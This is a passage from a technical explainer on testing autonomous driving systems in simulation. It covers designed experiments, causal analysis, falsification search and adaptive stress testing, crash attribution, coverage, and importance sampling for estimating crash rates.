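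An edit can also change more than the intended input. A generator that adds a fallen tree may also blur the lane markings, and the planner may be reacting to the blur. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), which inserts a single hazard into a real scene, uses software to check that each image is physically plausible and realistic and that the background is undisturbed. It also specifies a range of acceptable responses for each kind of hazard, so a car that changes lanes isn't marked wrong just because another car would have braked.

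Testers can also compare the edited scene with an unedited scene from the same generator, because any planning errors caused by the generator's images alone will appear in both. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) made this comparison for three kinds of edit: another vehicle cutting in, a new appearance for the vehicle ahead, and a different motion of the self-driving car itself. All three made planning substantially worse than in the unedited generated scenes. This rules out the generator's general style as the explanation, though an edit can still introduce a flaw of its own.

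*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) changes the planner's internal representation of individual road users, rather than using generated images, to measure how much the planner relies on those that shouldn't affect its driving. The method takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but it doesn't test whether the cameras would have detected those road users.

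None of these open-loop experiments shows that a car would crash. Two well-known end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, did well in open-loop tests, but *LaWanle* (2026) cites closed-loop tests in which they collided in 89% and 93% of runs when faced with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The usual open-loop scores reward a model for extrapolating the car's own recent motion. Such a model may pass a metamorphic test because it hardly uses the camera and so hardly reacts to fog.

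A controlled experiment can also run in closed loop. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unusual route in the CARLA driving simulator with an ordinary version. According to *BLUE* (2026), which uses the test, the 100 pairs of routes average 219 metres, and both routes in a pair have the same road layout, starting points, traffic and goal. The 17 kinds of change include crossing animals, unfamiliar-looking obstacles and a fully blocked road. If a model completes the ordinary route but crashes on the unusual one, the change is the likely cause, and the crash actually happened in the simulation.

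In a closed-loop test, the test equipment can also affect the result, so it needs to be controlled for. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test, can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, so an edit that confuses the model might not change the car's path. The paper also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a vehicle stood still. Across eight models, the score and the time spent standing still had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

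### Ten factors at four levels

So far each experiment has changed one thing. A pedestrian crossing the road has many more that could matter: the light, the road surface, the pedestrian's clothing, speed and direction, the car's speed, parked vehicles, oncoming headlights, rain and dirt on the lens. With four settings for each of these ten factors, there are

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations

At one minute each, running them all would take two years on a single simulator.

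With ten factors that each have four settings, one-at-a-time testing takes 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 runs, one for the baseline and one for each alternative setting. For example, if the baseline is noon, a dry road and a pedestrian in light clothing, testers try dusk, a wet road and dark clothing in separate runs, keeping everything else at the baseline. If the car hits the pedestrian only when all three occur together, none of the 31 runs will show the failure. Statisticians call this an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another.

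A pairwise design tests every setting of each factor at least once with every setting of every other factor. With ten factors of four settings each, any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of settings. Each run covers only one of them, so the design needs at least 16 runs. It can find a failure that requires both dusk and a wet road but doesn't depend on what the pedestrian is wearing.

It can still miss the failure that also requires dark clothing. Light, road surface and clothing have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and 16 runs can include at most 16 of them, so the design doesn't guarantee a run with dusk, a wet road and dark clothing together. Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 64 runs, and covering every combination of four takes at least 256.

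| Design | Runs | Will it include dusk, a wet road and dark clothing together? |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time from a safe baseline | 31 | No |
| Every pair of settings | At least 16 | Perhaps |
| Every combination of three settings | At least 64 | Yes |
| Everything | 1,048,576 | Yes |

How many factors to vary together depends on how many it typically takes to cause a failure, and nobody knows that in advance for a new ADS. Automated search, covered in the next section, uses the results of earlier runs to decide which combinations to try.

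All these designs start from a list of factors that somebody wrote. If the list omits standing water, running all 1,048,576 combinations won't include a flooded lane. The settings for each factor can also leave gaps. For example, "dry, damp, wet, icy" leaves out a road under 30 centimetres of water. A designed experiment can find unknown combinations of known factors, which are part of area 3 in the ISO 21448 table, but it can find an unlisted factor only by accident, as the Fraunhofer team did with the shadow.

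The results also don't give a failure rate for real driving, because about a quarter of the test runs take place at dusk, compared with far less than a quarter of the miles driven on roads.

### Separating a trigger from what accompanies it

Developers often have thousands of old runs and would like to learn from them without starting a new experiment. The difficulty is that factors in old data tend to occur together. Cars drive more slowly on bends, for instance, and bends are also where they drift out of the lane. The table below (with invented numbers) shows how often a car left its lane in 200 recorded runs:

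| Target speed | On bends | On straight roads | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |
| 40 mph | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

The faster runs went wrong more often on both kinds of road. Driving faster looks safer in the last column only because most of the slow runs took place on bends. Road type is a confounder here, a factor that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome.

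The correction is to work out what would happen if someone set the speed regardless of the road. Statisticians write this as do(speed), to distinguish it from merely observing a speed:

P(departure | do(speed)) = P(departure | speed, bend) × P(bend) + P(departure | speed, straight) × P(straight)

Half of the runs were on bends, so the adjusted risk is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 12.5% at 20 mph and 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 20% at 40 mph. The higher speed adds 7.5 percentage points to the risk, whereas the raw data showed a 3-point reduction.

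*Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) presents CART, a testing tool that predicts how changing one input would affect a test's outcome. The paper's example uses speed, road type and distance from the lane centre. CART starts with a database of finished simulator runs and infers a graph of which inputs affect which outcomes. It then takes a promising test, uses the graph to predict what would happen if one input had a different value, and runs only the best candidate in the simulator. It adds the result to the database and repeats the cycle.

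CART was tested on Pylot, a research driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Each test had 16 inputs, and the car had to meet six safety requirements, such as keeping its distance from other vehicles. In two-hour sessions that began with data from 100 earlier runs, CART found an average of 13.65 violations. SAMOTA, a tool that predicts test results with ordinary machine learning, found 8.80 when given the same data, and random testing found 5.25. When the sessions began with only 39 earlier runs, chosen to cover combinations of four factors, CART found 10.95 and SAMOTA 9.45, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the tools got Pylot to violate the requirement about pedestrians.

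CART is evidently good at finding violations, but this only indirectly tests whether its graph has the causes right, because a graph with a wrong arrow could still lead to productive tests. The method also assumes that the data include every common cause of the factors it analyses. Without a record of road type, the correction above is impossible, and the graph might wrongly show speed as the cause. Even with full data, the algorithms sometimes can't determine which way an arrow should point.

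Giamattei and colleagues note that controlled experiments establish causes more accurately, though they can be expensive or impossible. In a simulator they are usually possible. If a tester picks the speed and the road independently at random, fast runs are as likely to be on bends as slow ones, so the two are not confounded. Causal analysis is more useful for recorded driving, where nobody chose the conditions, and for databases from earlier searches, which tend to contain the combinations those searches favoured.

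One example lists ten tests in which Pylot failed to keep its distance from another vehicle. Nine of them had a motorcycle or bicycle nearby, so the obstacle detector may have trouble with two-wheeled vehicles. But the tenth had none, and Pylot passed another test despite a two-wheeler in the next lane. To check whether the two-wheeler causes the failure, engineers can remove it from one of the nine failing tests and run the test again.

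### Reducing a failing scenario

Testers can reduce a failing scenario to a smaller version that still fails by resetting its factors one at a time. They start with the failing run, reset one factor to a harmless value and repeat the test. If the car still fails, they leave that factor reset; otherwise, they restore it. They then do the same with each remaining factor.

In the crash involving a pedestrian in dark clothing on a wet road at dusk, the seven other factors also have unusual settings. The collision still happens without the parked van, so the tester leaves the van out. Changing dusk to noon prevents the collision, so the tester restores dusk. After ten runs, only the three necessary conditions remain. One-at-a-time testing can identify these conditions when it starts from the crash, although it missed the failure completely when it started from a safe scene.

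When resetting an input doesn't stop the failure, the tester has to leave it reset while testing the next one. Suppose a failing run has both glare and a dirty lens, and either would be enough to hide a pedestrian. Removing only one of them won't prevent the collision, so a tester who restored the full scene each time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the glare stays out, cleaning the lens prevents the collision, and the reduced scenario keeps the dirty lens but not the glare. Cleaning the lens first would leave the glare instead, so the reduction is worth repeating in a different order.

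A busy junction may have forty road users, and removing them one by one is slow. Testers can instead remove half of them at a time, and try removing smaller groups when the failure disappears. Programmers use the same approach, called delta debugging, to shorten inputs that crash software. For a quantity such as water depth, testers can halve the range repeatedly to find where the car starts to fail.

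Failures that happen only some of the time need more runs. If the car hits the pedestrian in 30% of attempts, one clean run after a reset is weak evidence that the reset made a difference. If the reset had no effect, the chance of nine clean runs in a row would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%, so nine are enough to conclude with reasonable confidence that it made a difference. Testing ten factors could then take up to 90 runs. The tester must also check that any failure after a reset is the same one as before. With the van gone, the car may arrive sooner and hit a cyclist instead.

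*CounterScene* (2026) starts instead with a safe scene, identifies the one road user whose behaviour is keeping it safe, such as a driver who yields at a junction, and removes the safety margin that behaviour provides. If the ADS then crashes, the tester already has a safe and an unsafe version of the scene that differ only slightly. But some of these crashes may be unavoidable for any driver and so reveal no fault in the ADS. *CCTest* (2025) breaks complex scenarios into simple ones and puts the autopilot under test in control of every vehicle, so that a violation can't be attributed to another driver.

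A reduced scenario shows which conditions outside the car led to the failure, but engineers also need to know which part of the software went wrong. Several research tools analyze accident recordings to find this. *ACAV* starts with the messages that the ADS's modules sent one another and aims to identify the decisions and actions that caused the accident. *ROCAS*, by Feng, Ye and colleagues, varies both the physical scene and the software. For example, if the crash no longer happens when the software receives the pedestrian's true position, the fault is probably in perception.

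## Searching simulated traffic for failures

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the ADS breaks a stated safety requirement, such as never touching another vehicle.

A motorway cut-in makes a simple example (the numbers are invented). The ADS is driving at 30 m/s when a car enters its lane ahead, travelling at a constant 20 m/s. After 0.5 seconds the ADS starts braking at 6 m/s². The gap between the vehicles is closing at 10 m/s, so it shrinks by 5 m before the braking starts. Getting rid of the closing speed then uses up another 8.3 m:

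gap needed = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 13.3 m

A search program doesn't have this formula, so it has to find the failure by trial. Engineers first choose the scenario's parameters and their ranges, here a starting gap between 0 and 40 m. The simulator runs the ADS in closed loop with one value, say 40 m. A safety score then reduces the run to a number, such as the smallest distance between the two vehicles, which is 26.7 m for this run. Finally, an optimiser uses the scores so far to propose the next scenario. A gap of 30 m scores 16.7 and a gap of 20 m scores 6.7, so the optimiser tries 12 m and the ADS crashes. If the score had been only "crash" or "no crash", the first three runs would have scored the same, with nothing to show that smaller gaps were closer to a crash.

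Most searches vary more parameters. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) describes each scenario with 11 numbers: the position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of two vehicles, plus the choice of a recorded manoeuvre for one of them. With that many parameters, the score no longer falls in a straight line, and the results depend heavily on how the optimiser picks the next scenario to try.

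### Ways of choosing the next scenario

Evolutionary search starts with a batch of random scenarios and keeps the most dangerous. It mixes their parameters, makes small random changes and runs the new batch. It can handle lanes and speeds together and needs only a score from the simulator, but it must run a full simulation for every candidate.

Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each test so that it can run fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the score of each untried scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tests a scenario where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* that existing searches of this kind mostly suit simple scenarios and become inefficient as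 the number of parameters grows. Their method uses a neural network to predict each scenario's chance of failure. It mostly tests scenarios where that chance is above a chosen threshold, but draws a fixed share at random from ordinary traffic in case the network is wrong.

A program trained by reinforcement learning can control another road user throughout the run. It learns by trial and error which action to take at each moment. Unlike a fixed list of starting conditions, it can respond to what the ADS does, for example by making a car brake just as the ADS starts to change lanes.

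If a simulation's equations are differentiable, gradient methods can calculate how a small change to another car's path would change the safety score, then shift the path in the more dangerous direction. KING, a well-known example, does this with a simple model of how vehicles move. Gradient methods take far less guesswork, but many simulators and commercial driving systems don't provide gradients, and the search tends to find the nearest failure rather than the most important one.

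Generative models are trained on recorded traffic. A diffusion model, for instance, learns to turn random noise into vehicle movements like those in the recordings, and a search can steer that process towards crashes. These categories overlap. For example, Humeniuk and colleagues first train an adversary car with reinforcement learning. They then use evolutionary search to vary the starting conditions while the adversary replays its recorded actions and the ADS responds live.

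### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. Researchers first applied it to aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, a paper on cars, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), writes the objective as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

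Here s is the state of the simulated world at each time step, and a is the disturbance the search applies, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. E is the set of states that count as failures, and P is the probability of the whole sequence.

P is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its logarithm is a sum that a learning program can accumulate step by step. The reward in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) is 0 on reaching a failure, minus infinity if the run ends without one, and log P(a | s) at every other step. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so improbable disturbances lower the total reward the most. Suppose one crash takes five disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1, for a combined probability of 0.00001. Another takes one disturbance with a probability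 of 0.001 and four ordinary ones at 0.9, for a combined probability of about 0.00066. AST should favor the second crash because it is about 66 times as likely.

A penalty of minus infinity doesn't reflect how close the program came to a collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. They tested a simple driving model as it approached a crossing at 25 mph. In one scenario, reinforcement learning needed 800,000 simulator steps, compared with 491 million for an older tree-search method (the total for 100 runs). When the pedestrian started further back, reinforcement learning again needed 800,000 steps but tree search needed only 1.85 million, so the advantage depended heavily on the scenario.

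The driving model in that experiment was easy to defeat, since it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried AST on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work, and some of its staff are co-authors. The scenario was a motorway cut-in, and the search changed only the error in the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle was. The researchers compared AST with random errors and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which repeatedly retrains a diffusion model on the most dangerous errors found so far. AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation:

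| How the errors were chosen | Evaluation runs | Runs that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0 |
| DiFS | 300 | 9 |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% |

A standard textbook driving model crashed in 40.1% of runs with random errors, so the commercial planner was much harder to crash. AST still made it crash, but the crashes tended to follow a single pattern and required far less probable errors than the crashes DiFS found. Reinforcement learning only approximates the AST objective, and here it evidently found failures much less likely than the most likely one.

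The errors came from an assumed bell curve whose spread grew with distance, not from measurements of the truck's sensors. Warner and colleagues intended the curve as an upper limit that real sensors' errors should stay within. The crashes therefore show how the planner would behave if perception went wrong in these ways, but they don't show that perception does go wrong in these ways.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

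In two of Koren and colleagues' three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had the same problem in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that AST returned, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped, which gives an engineer nothing to fix in the ADS.

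The cut-in example shows why searches drift towards such crashes. An ideal car that brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay needs a gap of 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 m. The possible gaps therefore fall into three ranges:

| Gap when the car enters | The ADS | The ideal car | What a crash shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 13.3 m | Avoids it | Avoids it | – |
| 6.25 to 13.3 m | Crashes | Avoids it | A fault of the ADS |
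| Less than 6.25 m | Crashes | Crashes | Braking could not prevent it |

Suppose the optimiser maximises impact speed. At a gap of 12 m, the ADS hits the other car at a relative speed of 4 m/s. At 5 m or less, it hits at the full 10 m/s because it has not begun to brake. The optimiser will therefore settle on gaps under 5 m, where even the ideal car crashes. Random testing is better at exposing the fault. With gaps spread evenly from 0 to 40 m, a third of the runs end in a crash, and just over half of those crashes expose the fault.

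Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One added a bonus for failures unlike those already found. The 25 results then included four in which the car was at fault for approaching a pedestrian too closely and six in which the second car followed the first too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. The other change counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper responses.

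Responsibility-attributed search looks for crashes that a competent driver would have avoided. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a version called CARS. After a crash, CARS repeats the scene with the other vehicle's movements unchanged and a reference driver controlling the braking in place of the ADS. If the reference driver doesn't crash, CARS attributes the collision to the ADS. The main reference driver, taken from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s².

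CARS produced 408 collisions with a research planner in simulated city traffic, and 362 of them (88.7%) were attributable to the planner. For three other generators, the shares were 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8%, although the highest is based on only about 29 collisions. The share for CARS fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts, where a car can often avoid a collision only by steering, which the reference driver can't do. Because of this limitation, CARS also classes some avoidable crashes as unavoidable.

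Xiao and colleagues describe attribution as part of the objective, but their published reward function has no term for it. The function rewards the adversary for approaching the ADS, closing in sideways and hitting it, and attribution is checked afterwards. The high share may come from rewarding a sustained approach, which gives the ADS more time to respond than a sudden swerve would. Humeniuk and colleagues include attribution in the reward. Their adversary earns 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for one it caused by moving in too close. This seems to matter, because an older adversary that earned points for any crash found fewer valid failures than an evolutionary search that couldn't react to the ADS.

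Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on the standard. In the cut-in example, the UN reference driver would need at least 10 × 0.75 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 15.8 m if it began reacting when the car entered the lane. That is more than the 13.3 m the ADS needs, so none of the ADS's crashes would be attributable to it. Humeniuk and colleagues judge the other driver's conduct instead. Their formula for a safe cut-in allows for the possibility that the car ahead will brake hard, and at these speeds it requires a gap of 61 m:

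| Standard | Gap required | Crashes blamed on the ADS in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal car | 6.25 m | Gaps of 6.25 to 13.3 m |
| UN reference driver, reacting on entry | At least 15.8 m | None |
| Safe cut-in rule in *Dynasto* | 61 m | None |

A developer that wants to improve its braking would learn more from the ideal car, while a regulator deciding whether the ADS drives at least as well as a careful person might reasonably choose the UN driver. A claim that a search found no attributable crashes means little unless it states the reference's reaction time and braking.

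Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on when the tester applies the standard. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine DiFS crashes as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². But on average the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so braking earlier and more gently might have prevented some of them. The same problem arises for the example ADS at a gap of 12 m, where braking at 4.2 m/s² would be enough when the car enters. Half a second later it would take 7.1 m/s², so a tester who applied the standard then would class an avoidable crash as unavoidable.

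### Keeping the other road users believable

A crash can be avoidable but implausible. A driver who swerves back and forth to stay in front of a robotaxi may leave it plenty of room to brake, but hardly anyone drives like that. A child running out from behind a parked van is plausible, but sometimes no driver could stop in time.

The simplest realism constraint is to require that the adversary's movements be physically possible. Xiao and colleagues measured how often the adversary exceeded limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). CARS exceeded at least one limit in 0.04% of time steps, compared with between 13% and 73% for the three other generators. Physical limits still allow movements that a real driver wouldn't make. CARS trains its adversary to hit the ADS, and a deliberate collision can stay within all of these limits.

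Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, add a penalty for behaviour that departs from recorded traffic. In simplified form, their search minimises

safety score + λ × departure from ordinary traffic

where a low safety score means more danger and λ sets the price of unusual behaviour. The search also changes only a few road users in each scene and leaves the rest alone. Guo and colleagues report finding 9% more collisions than the best rival method on one collection of recorded traffic and up to 21% more on another, while keeping the traffic realistic.

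If λ is too low, the search returns unrealistic scenarios, and if it is too high, the search stays close to ordinary driving, where a good ADS rarely fails. No value is obviously correct, because recordings contain few of the rare events that testers most want to find. A model trained on these recordings can easily classify a real but unusual hazard, such as a driver going the wrong way, as unrealistic.

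AST's objective includes a realism constraint, but that constraint is only as good as the probabilities behind it. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian on average keeps walking in a straight line, whatever the approaching car does. Real people hesitate, speed up or step back. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reproduces several of these behaviors, and its model led to fewer collisions than the CARLA simulator's default pedestrian under the same conditions. A tester could therefore change the number of crashes by replacing the pedestrian model, without changing the ADS.

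### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures may mean that the ADS has none within the chosen ranges, or that the search was poor. Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried AST with different settings, including the learning rate, which controls how strongly each result changes the program's behaviour. With the same planner and cut-in each time, 96% of runs ended in a crash at two middle learning rates, but only 3% did at a higher rate and a lower one. A team testing a slightly better planner with only a badly chosen setting might have found no crashes and concluded that the planner was safe.

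The safety score can also mislead the optimiser. Suppose the example ADS has a second fault and loses track of the other car when the gap is between 31 and 32 m. The scores at 30 and 40 m don't reveal this fault, so a search that follows them down towards 13 m will miss it. Random tests partly guard against this. Yang and colleagues point out that their method will eventually reach every failing state, because some of its tests always come from ordinary traffic, but this can take a very long time. If a tenth of the tests are random and a failing state turns up once in a million random draws, finding it takes 10 million tests on average, unless the neural network predicts it first.

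Coverage measures show which parameter values a search has tested. Engineers commonly divide each parameter's range into bands and count how many bands, or combinations of bands, the tests have reached. If all the tests had gaps below 15 m, the band containing 31 m would be empty. Engineers could then direct more tests there, even though the optimiser had not steered the search there.

The coverage percentage depends almost entirely on what the engineers count. If a scenario has 11 parameters, each divided into ten bands, there are 100 billion ways to choose one band from every parameter, and 4,000 random tests cover at most 0.000004% of them. The same tests will almost certainly cover 100% of the 5,500 combinations of bands from two parameters, so a report could truthfully give either figure.

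Full coverage doesn't rule out a failure either. The ADS passes a single test at 18 m, which covers the band from 10 to 20 m, but it would crash at 12 m. Narrower bands help but need more tests. As with designed experiments, the tests also leave out any parameter that nobody listed. Zhang and colleagues knew of no method for defining an ODD completely, so nobody has a full list of conditions to measure coverage against.

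### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

A successful search can produce hundreds of crashes with only a few causes. Humeniuk and colleagues' search found about 200 distinct failures for each of two simple driving programs in a two-dimensional motorway simulator. To group the failures, the researchers wrote each one as a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes, brakes again, collision", and counted how many events they would have to change to turn one sequence into another. The 200 failures fell into about 12 patterns.

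Their full method found 60–70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. When they replaced its evolutionary stage with random starting conditions, the number of failure patterns fell only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. For one of the two programs, the evolutionary version found 31% more failures than the random version, but many of the extra failures were apparently variations on patterns that both versions found. The number of patterns is therefore more useful to an engineer deciding what to repair, though it depends on how finely the software sorts the crashes.

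The share of AST or DiFS runs that end in a crash does not measure how often the ADS would fail on the road. In the same cut-in, Warner and colleagues' planner crashed in 94.6% of runs with AST, 3% with DiFS and none with random errors. Only the random runs drew errors at the frequency the researchers had assumed. By the failure-free formula, 2,000 such runs without a crash give 95% confidence that the planner crashes in less than 0.15% of these cut-ins. The DiFS share is at least 20 times that limit, and the AST share is more than 600 times. Even the 0.15% limit applies only to this simulated cut-in with these assumed errors.

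The cut-in example has the same problem. Gaps spread evenly between 0 and 40 m produce a crash in a third of the runs, but if only one real cut-in in 10,000 leaves less than 13.3 m, the ADS would crash in 0.01% of real cut-ins. To convert the first figure to the second, engineers need to weight each result by how often its gap occurs in real traffic relative to the tests. These weights are easy to calculate when the gaps were spread evenly but much harder after an evolutionary search, because each batch of scenarios depends on which ones crashed in the batch before.

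## Estimating crash rates from simulated rare events

Importance sampling lets engineers test dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur and still estimate how often the ADS would crash in ordinary traffic. It avoids the difficulty with evolutionary search because every test comes from a distribution that the engineers have written down, so they know how likely each scenario was to come up. If q(x) is the probability of drawing scenario x in the tests and p(x) is its probability in ordinary traffic, a crash in scenario x counts as p(x)/q(x) crashes:

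estimated crash rate = (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the tests that ended in a crash) / (number of all tests)

In the cut-in example, the ADS crashes when the gap is less than 13.3 m, and one real cut-in in 10,000 is that tight. A thousand tests drawn from ordinary traffic would probably not include a single crash. Suppose the engineers instead give half of their 1,000 tests a gap under 13.3 m. About 500 tests end in a crash, each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is

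500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is the true rate. Short gaps come up 5,000 times as often in these tests as on the road, but each crash counts for a 5,000th as much, so the two changes cancel. This works for any q that can produce every possible crash. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that if the engineers repeated the whole set of tests many times, their estimates would average out at the true rate.

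### How an unbiased estimate can hide a risk

A single set of tests can still be badly wrong. Suppose the ADS also has the second fault from the previous section, losing track of the other car at gaps of 31 to 32 m, and that this ends in a crash 2% of the time. The engineers don't know about the tracking fault, so they give those gaps almost no tests (the numbers are invented):

| Gap | Share of real cut-ins (p) | Share of tests (q) | Weight (p/q) | Chance of a crash |
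|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13.3 m | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 100% |
| 31 to 32 m | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 2% |
| All others | 0.9899 | 0.4999 | 1.98 | 0% |

The true crash rate is now 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0003, and two thirds of it comes from the tracking fault. But 1,000 tests have only about a 0.2% chance of including a crash at 31 to 32 m. Without one, the engineers will report a rate of about 0.0001, a third of the true rate, with a margin of error of only about 6%, because they calculate the margin from the crashes they saw. If the tests do include such a crash, it counts as 100 crashes, and the estimate jumps to about 0.1, more than 300 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased because these results average out at 0.0003, but it is almost never close to the true rate.

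If q assigned those gaps zero probability, the estimate would be wrong even on average. Yang and colleagues limit this problem in their search by drawing a fixed share of the tests from ordinary traffic. If that share is a tenth, q is never less than a tenth of p, so no crash can count as more than ten. The engineers would still need about 50,000 tests to expect one crash from the tracking fault.

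The ideal q draws only scenarios that end in a crash, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so one test would give the exact answer. But nobody can build this distribution without already knowing the crash rate, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### An early test of a whole driving system

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to complete driving programs, including perception. They rebuilt about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California in a game engine and placed the car under test among five others, which imitated drivers in recordings of real motorway traffic. One driving program relied mainly on simulated lidar, and another also used rendered camera images.

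The researchers found the test distribution, q, with the cross-entropy method. The program simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous 1%, reweights them to match their natural frequency and shifts q towards them. It repeats this with new batches, for up to 100 rounds in this study. The researchers then fix q and draw from it the tests used to estimate the crash rate. In the resulting traffic, the other cars boxed in the car under test, and those behind it started 20% faster.

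The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. For the rarest event the researchers measured with the lidar program, 100,000 importance-sampled runs gave an estimated probability of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of ordinary runs gave 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14.1, so the gain in precision was modest. An ordinary test with 1.3 million runs gave 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1.

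O'Kelly and colleagues counted runs in which the time-to-collision, the seconds left before an impact if nobody changed course, fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds, so their estimates are not quite crash rates. They measured time-to-collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes count as more dangerous than front or rear collisions. An engineer who cares most about head-on crashes would need a different measure.

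### The curse of rarity

A speed-up of 20 doesn't help much when a crash happens once in several million tests. Larger gains are difficult because a drive involves many more choices than a single cut-in. Each nearby car may choose an action ten times a second, and the weight of the run is the product of p/q over all these choices. Suppose a run has 1,000 choices and each ratio is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. The average weight is still 1, but a typical run has a weight of about 0.007. A few runs with very large weights bring the average up to 1, so the estimate becomes as erratic as it was with the tracking fault.

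Liu and Feng call the combination of rare events and a huge number of variables the "curse of rarity". In the 2024 version of their paper, they argue that a neural network learns mostly from noise because nearly all the data contain no useful information about dangerous events, and that it makes little difference whether the distribution of those events has a long tail. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that if only one sample in a million is informative, the variance of the training signal is at least a million times what it would be if the software ignored the rest. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because its failures become rarer.

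Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) dealt with both the weights and the training in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Their simulated traffic behaves naturally almost all the time. When the software calculates that a crash could follow within about a second, it picks the most dangerous nearby car and a dangerous manoeuvre for it. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre between 0.1% and 99.9%. Every other car keeps its natural probabilities, so its ratios are exactly 1 and don't affect the weight.

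The researchers trained the network only on safety-critical moments, when another car's actions could noticeably change the chance of a crash. They discarded all other moments and joined the safety-critical ones as if each had led directly to the next. They call this method dense deep reinforcement learning.

In a separate experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest cars and was trained only to cause crashes. Each car had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second: 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. The software discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. From the remaining data, the network learned to cause crashes more often, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

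Feng and colleagues wanted to measure a crash rate rather than cause as many crashes as possible, so they rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the weighted estimate. This method failed when the network learned from traffic it controlled. If the network stopped choosing a manoeuvre that led to a crash, that crash no longer appeared in the training data, and further training could not correct the omission. The resulting tests underestimated the crash rate, much as the invented tests did with the tracking fault.

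The researchers solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy. At critical moments, it chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise followed natural behaviour. The network therefore kept seeing crashes that its own traffic might not have included.

### From 190 million tests to 91,000

The basic experiment used a simulated two-lane motorway, with 400 metres of driving in each test. Feng and colleagues ran both ordinary and accelerated traffic to compare the results:

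| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Accelerated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | About 234 million | About 3.15 million |
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Crashes this implies | About 37 | About 10,000 |
| Tests needed for the chosen precision | 190 million | 91,000 on average |

The accelerated traffic produced crashes about 20,000 times as often as the unaccelerated traffic, so each crash had to count as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment.

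The chosen precision was a relative half-width of 0.3, which means a margin of error of 30% of the estimate either way. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Rare Events*, give the usual formula for the number of ordinary tests:

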